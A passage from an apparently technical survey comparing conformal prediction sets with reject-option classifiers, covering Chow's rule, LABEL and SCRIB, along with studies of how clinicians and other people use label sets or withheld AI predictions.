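All these methods fix an error level and let the sets grow as large as necessary. A user can instead fix the set size and minimise the error rate. The best-known example is the top-5 rule for ImageNet, which always returns the five most probable classes. It returns unnecessary labels for easy images and may return too few for hard ones. Denis and Hebiri (2017) limited the average size instead, so the number of labels can vary from case to case.

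When the average size is limited, the best rule again gives each case every label whose probability reaches a single threshold. So if the class probabilities are known, the two problems lead to the same family of rules, and fixing either the average size or the total error rate determines the other.

Controlling the average set size and controlling the error rate require different data to set the threshold. Unlabelled cases are enough for set size, which depends only on the features and the model, whereas the error rate also depends on the true labels. In an ImageNet experiment that Chzhen and colleagues repeated ten times, a threshold for an average of five labels stabilised with less data than one for a 5% error rate. With few calibration cases, the error-rate threshold also tended to allow more than 5% errors. Chzhen and colleagues calculated it from the plain empirical quantile, without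 the small-sample correction used in split conformal prediction.

An error limit makes sense where missing the correct label can do great harm, as in medical diagnosis. A size limit works better when someone has time to check only a few candidate labels per case, but the error rate then depends on the data. Chzhen and colleagues conclude that neither is better in general. They trace the error-limited version from its origins in conformal prediction through Lei's two-class paper and LABEL.

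Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan (2025), in *Randomized multi-class classification under system constraints*, treat both problems with one method. For each case, their classifier includes each label in the set with some probability. The error rate and the average set size are linear in these probabilities, so either can be minimized while the other is constrained. The user can add further linear constraints, for example that the set must usually contain the label an older classifier would have chosen. The paper takes the error-limited problem for sets from LABEL and cites Lei's 2014 paper separately, for its analysis of classifiers that may decline to answer. Its experiments cover fairness and declining to answer, and it does not develop the detailed theory for prediction sets.

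## How does it differ from a classifier that declines to answer?

With two classes, a user who gets the answer "1 or 2" learns no more than one who gets no answer. Lei's two-class rule is therefore also a classifier with a reject option, and *Consistency of plug-in confidence sets for classification in semi-supervised learning* (Denis and Hebiri, 2015) cites it as one. Lei's rule differs from older reject-option rules in what the user fixes in advance. With three or more classes, a set of labels can rule out some classes, which a refusal can't.

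### The cost of declining

Much of the work on the reject option builds on a rule that C. K. Chow published in 1970. The rule assigns a loss of 1 to a wrong answer, 0 to a correct answer, and ρ to declining. The expected loss of answering with the most probable label is the probability that this label is wrong. The rule declines when that probability exceeds ρ, so it answers only if the largest class probability is at least 1 − ρ. With K classes, the largest probability is always at least 1/K, so the rule never declines if ρ is above 1 − 1/K.

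In the example with two equally common bell curves, Lei's rule at 95% coverage returns both labels when each has a probability of at least 0.216. Chow's rule with ρ = 0.216 declines in the same cases. A user of Chow's rule might arrive at this threshold by judging an inconclusive result to be about a fifth as bad as a mistake, while a user of Lei's might arrive at it by allowing the classifier to miss 5% of each class.

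Lei's rule and Chow's rule no longer match when class 1 is nineteen times as common as class 2. Lei's thresholds are then about 0.84 for class 1 and 0.014 for class 2, so a case gets both labels if its probability of belonging to class 2 is between 0.014 and 0.16. A case with a probability of one half gets only the label "2", although it is the first case Chow's rule would decline to answer. No single value of ρ makes Chow's rule reproduce Lei's here. A rule based on penalties can do so only if it penalizes missing a member of class 2 about 70 times as heavily as declining, and a false alarm about 1.2 times as heavily as declining.

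*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) proposed a separate threshold for each class before Lei used them, but for a different reason. Chow's rule gives the best trade-off between errors and refusals only if the class probabilities are correct, and in practice they are estimates.

### Two meanings of "coverage"

In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) call the same idea selective classification. Their classifier has two parts, one that predicts a label and one that decides whether to give it. They call the share of cases it answers its "coverage" and the error rate among those answers its "risk".

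Lei uses "coverage" differently, and the two measures can move in opposite directions. In the example with equally common classes, Lei's rule with 95% coverage gives a single label to 69% of cases, so its coverage in El-Yaniv and Wiener's sense is 69%. Raising Lei's coverage to 99% lowers El-Yaniv and Wiener's to 38%.

El-Yaniv and Wiener also studied a different source of doubt. They assumed that some rule in a known collection classifies every case correctly, so the classes don't overlap and Lei's best rule would never need to return two labels. The only reason to decline is that the training data haven't yet shown which rule is right. Their strategy keeps every rule that fits the training data and answers only when all of them agree. It never makes a mistake, and no other error-free strategy can answer more cases. If the collection is finite, the share of cases it declines shrinks in inverse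 proportion to the number of training cases. For linear classifiers, however, some distributions force any error-free strategy to decline every case.

When classes overlap, the user has to accept some errors but can choose which quantity to control. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* lists three options: set a penalty for declining, cap the error rate among the answers, or require a minimum share of cases answered. Lei's rule adds a fourth option, capping the share of each class that the classifier misses.

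### How often is a single label wrong?

Lei's caps limit how often the classifier misses each class, but they don't directly limit the error rate among single-label answers. In the example with equally common classes, the 95% rule misses 5% of each class. A two-label answer can't be wrong, so all the mistakes are among the 69% of cases that get one label, and 7.3% of those answers are wrong. Lowering that rate to 5% would mean returning both labels for about 43% of cases instead of 31%.

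Denis and Hebiri focus on the error rate among the cases answered. The user chooses the share of cases to answer, and the classifier answers those whose most probable label has the highest probability. Denis and Hebiri prove that no other rule that answers the same share has a lower error rate. They don't cap the error rate, so the user learns it only after choosing the share. For two normally distributed classes, their formula gives an error rate of 7.3% when the classifier answers 69% of cases, since this is again the same rule, and about 4% when it answers half.

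In the simulations, the benefit of declining depended heavily on the problem. In the harder problem, a classifier that used the true class probabilities and answered only the clearest tenth of cases still got 24% of those cases wrong. About half the cases in that problem had class probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6.

| Share answered | Error rate, easier problem | Error rate, harder problem |
|---|---|---|
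| 100% | 22% | 39% |
| 50% | 9% | 33% |
| 10% | 2% | 24% |

Fixing the share answered makes sense for a clinic that can get only a set number of second opinions. But as with ordinary classifiers, the overall error rate can be low even when the rate for a difficult class is high. *SCRIB* (2022), by Lin, Glass and colleagues, therefore lets the user cap the error rate among single-label answers separately for each class. It builds on LABEL and uses the same kind of rule, with one threshold per class.

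SCRIB's thresholds have no simple formula like LABEL's, because changing the threshold for one class also changes which members of the other classes get a single label. Lin and colleagues therefore search for good thresholds on held-out data. They adjust one threshold at a time to reduce the number of ambiguous answers, with a heavy penalty for exceeding any cap, and repeat the search from ten random starting points.

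They tested SCRIB on two sets of sleep recordings, one of heart recordings and one of chest X-rays. They capped each class's error rate at 15% for the heart data and 10% for the rest. The table shows how far a class's error rate exceeded its cap on average, in percentage points.

| Data | Selective classifier with one threshold | LABEL | SCRIB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep (ISRUC) | 8.6 | 4.2 | 1.8 |
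| Sleep (Sleep-EDF) | 16.9 | 7.2 | 0.9 |
| Heart | 46.2 | 21.6 | 0.9 |
| Chest X-rays | 5.7 | 6.4 | 3.7 |

Across the four datasets, SCRIB's excess was 35% to 88% smaller than the best alternative's. On the heart data, that alternative was a version of SCRIB with a single threshold. The difference on the X-rays was not statistically significant, and one X-ray class had only 34 validation images. LABEL was also at a disadvantage because Lin and colleagues set its error levels to the same percentages, even though it controls misses among all members of a class, not just those given a single label.

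Like Lei's error levels, SCRIB's caps apply to the members of each true class, not to the cases that get a particular label. In the example with a rare class 2, Lei's 95% rule would meet a cap of 7.3% for both classes, even though most of its single answers of "2" are wrong.

### Sets and refusals with many classes

Sadinle and colleagues compared LABEL with Chow's rule on three datasets. They counted a refusal as an answer that contains all K labels, and chose ρ so that both methods had the same total coverage. Chow's rule therefore gives an average of 1 + (K − 1)r labels, where r is the share of cases it refuses. The last column of the table shows this average.

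| Data | Classes | Total coverage | Labels per case, LABEL | Labels per case, Chow's rule | Cases refused by Chow's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 3 | 98% | 1.083 | 1.164 | 8% |
| Abalones | 3 | 90% | 1.78 | 2.02 | 51% |
| Postal digits | 10 | 98% | 1.27 | 2.09 | 12% |

LABEL returned fewer labels each time, but partly because of how the labels are counted. Each refused digit adds nine extra labels to the total, while an answer of "3 or 5" adds only one. LABEL left more cases that need a second look. Based on the counts Sadinle and colleagues report of how often each pair of digits appeared together, it returned several labels for at least 19% of the images, while Chow's rule refused only 12%.

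When the class probabilities are known, Chow's rule is best by this second measure. A refusal can't miss the true label, so a classifier that may refuse a fixed number of cases avoids the most errors by refusing those whose top label is most likely to be wrong. Lin and colleagues prefer this measure for medical uses because an expert must step in whenever the model is uncertain, however many labels it returns. LABEL's advantage matters when a short list makes the expert's work easier.

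The abalone data also show that Chow's rule can cover classes unevenly. It covered 95.5% of the young animals and 93.9% of the old ones, but only 78% of the middle-aged group, which overlaps with both. LABEL covered 90.7% of the middle-aged group at about the same total coverage.

A set is most useful when it indicates what to do next. *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026), a study of models for cancer analysis, describes a breast cancer patient whose set contained "indeterminate" and two subtypes that differ in the status of HER2, a protein that affects the choice of treatment. The clinician could see from the set that the patient needed another HER2 test, which a refusal to answer would not have shown. Across four tasks, the sets contained the correct label in 79.7% of the cases where the model's top label was wrong. That figure alone is weak evidence that sets are useful, since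 a classifier that always returned every label would score 100%.

### What people do with the answers

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues tested whether sets of labels help people choose the right one in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024). They randomly assigned 450 paid participants to one of three tasks: recognising objects in photographs, judging the emotion in online comments, or classifying names in sentences. Within each task, 50 people got no help, 50 always saw the model's three most probable labels, and 50 saw conformal sets of varying size. The two kinds of set contained the correct label about equally often.

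People who saw conformal sets were significantly more accurate than the other two groups in all three tasks. On the emotion task, their accuracy was 59.1%, compared with 55.4% for people who always saw three labels. When Cresswell and colleagues repeated this task with larger conformal sets (an average of 2.77 labels instead of 2.49), accuracy fell to 56.9%.

The trial by Cresswell and colleagues had no group in which the model declined to answer, so it can't show whether a set is better than a refusal. In an exploratory analysis, conformal sets helped most when they contained a single label, and a selective classifier could have given those answers too. On two of the three tasks, the model's top label was also right more often than the people it was helping. Their paper cites neither Lei nor LABEL.

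Refusals can also affect people's decisions. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians to treat hospital patients described in a survey. All the patients had acute respiratory failure, which could be due to pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination of these. The clinicians first worked without AI. Half of them then saw all the AI's predictions. The other half saw a message that the AI deferred to them in place of any prediction likely to be wrong. The results below are for the predictions withheld from the second group.

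| | No AI | Wrong advice shown | Advice withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding bad advice prevented the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments than they did without AI. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, or that the predictions still shown came to mind more easily. The increase in missed treatments was 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and 2 points among those who had, though the study was too small to test this difference.

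The result suggests that it isn't safe to assume people treat a refusal as if the AI weren't there. Showing them a set of all the plausible diagnoses might avoid the problem, but the study didn't test this. Its patients could also have several conditions at once, so Lei's assumption of one true label per case doesn't hold. Jabbour and colleagues build on El-Yaniv and Wiener's work and don't cite Lei or LABEL.

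*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best way to make decisions with a conformal set is not well defined. A set with 95% coverage doesn't show which of its labels is most probable, or how much weight a doctor should give to a diagnosis outside it.

Some systems use sets to decide how to involve people. Paat and Shen (2025), in *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts*, use the set for each image to choose which of several experts to rely on. In simulations with real experts' labels, this worked better than simpler ways of choosing experts. *Selective prediction-set models with coverage rate guarantees* combines sets with refusals for medical software, so the model gives guidance on easy cases and leaves difficult ones to a clinician.

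*Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) applies these methods to language models that answer medical multiple-choice questions. It converts a model's scores for the answer options into a conformal set with a target coverage of 90%, using 30% of the questions for calibration, and takes the size of the set as a measure of uncertainty. Its two methods are LAC, the later name for LABEL's approach, and adaptive prediction sets. The target is total coverage, which suits this use better than Lei's class-specific coverage. Questions whose correct answer is option C have nothing else in common, so there is little reason to guarantee coverage for them as a group.
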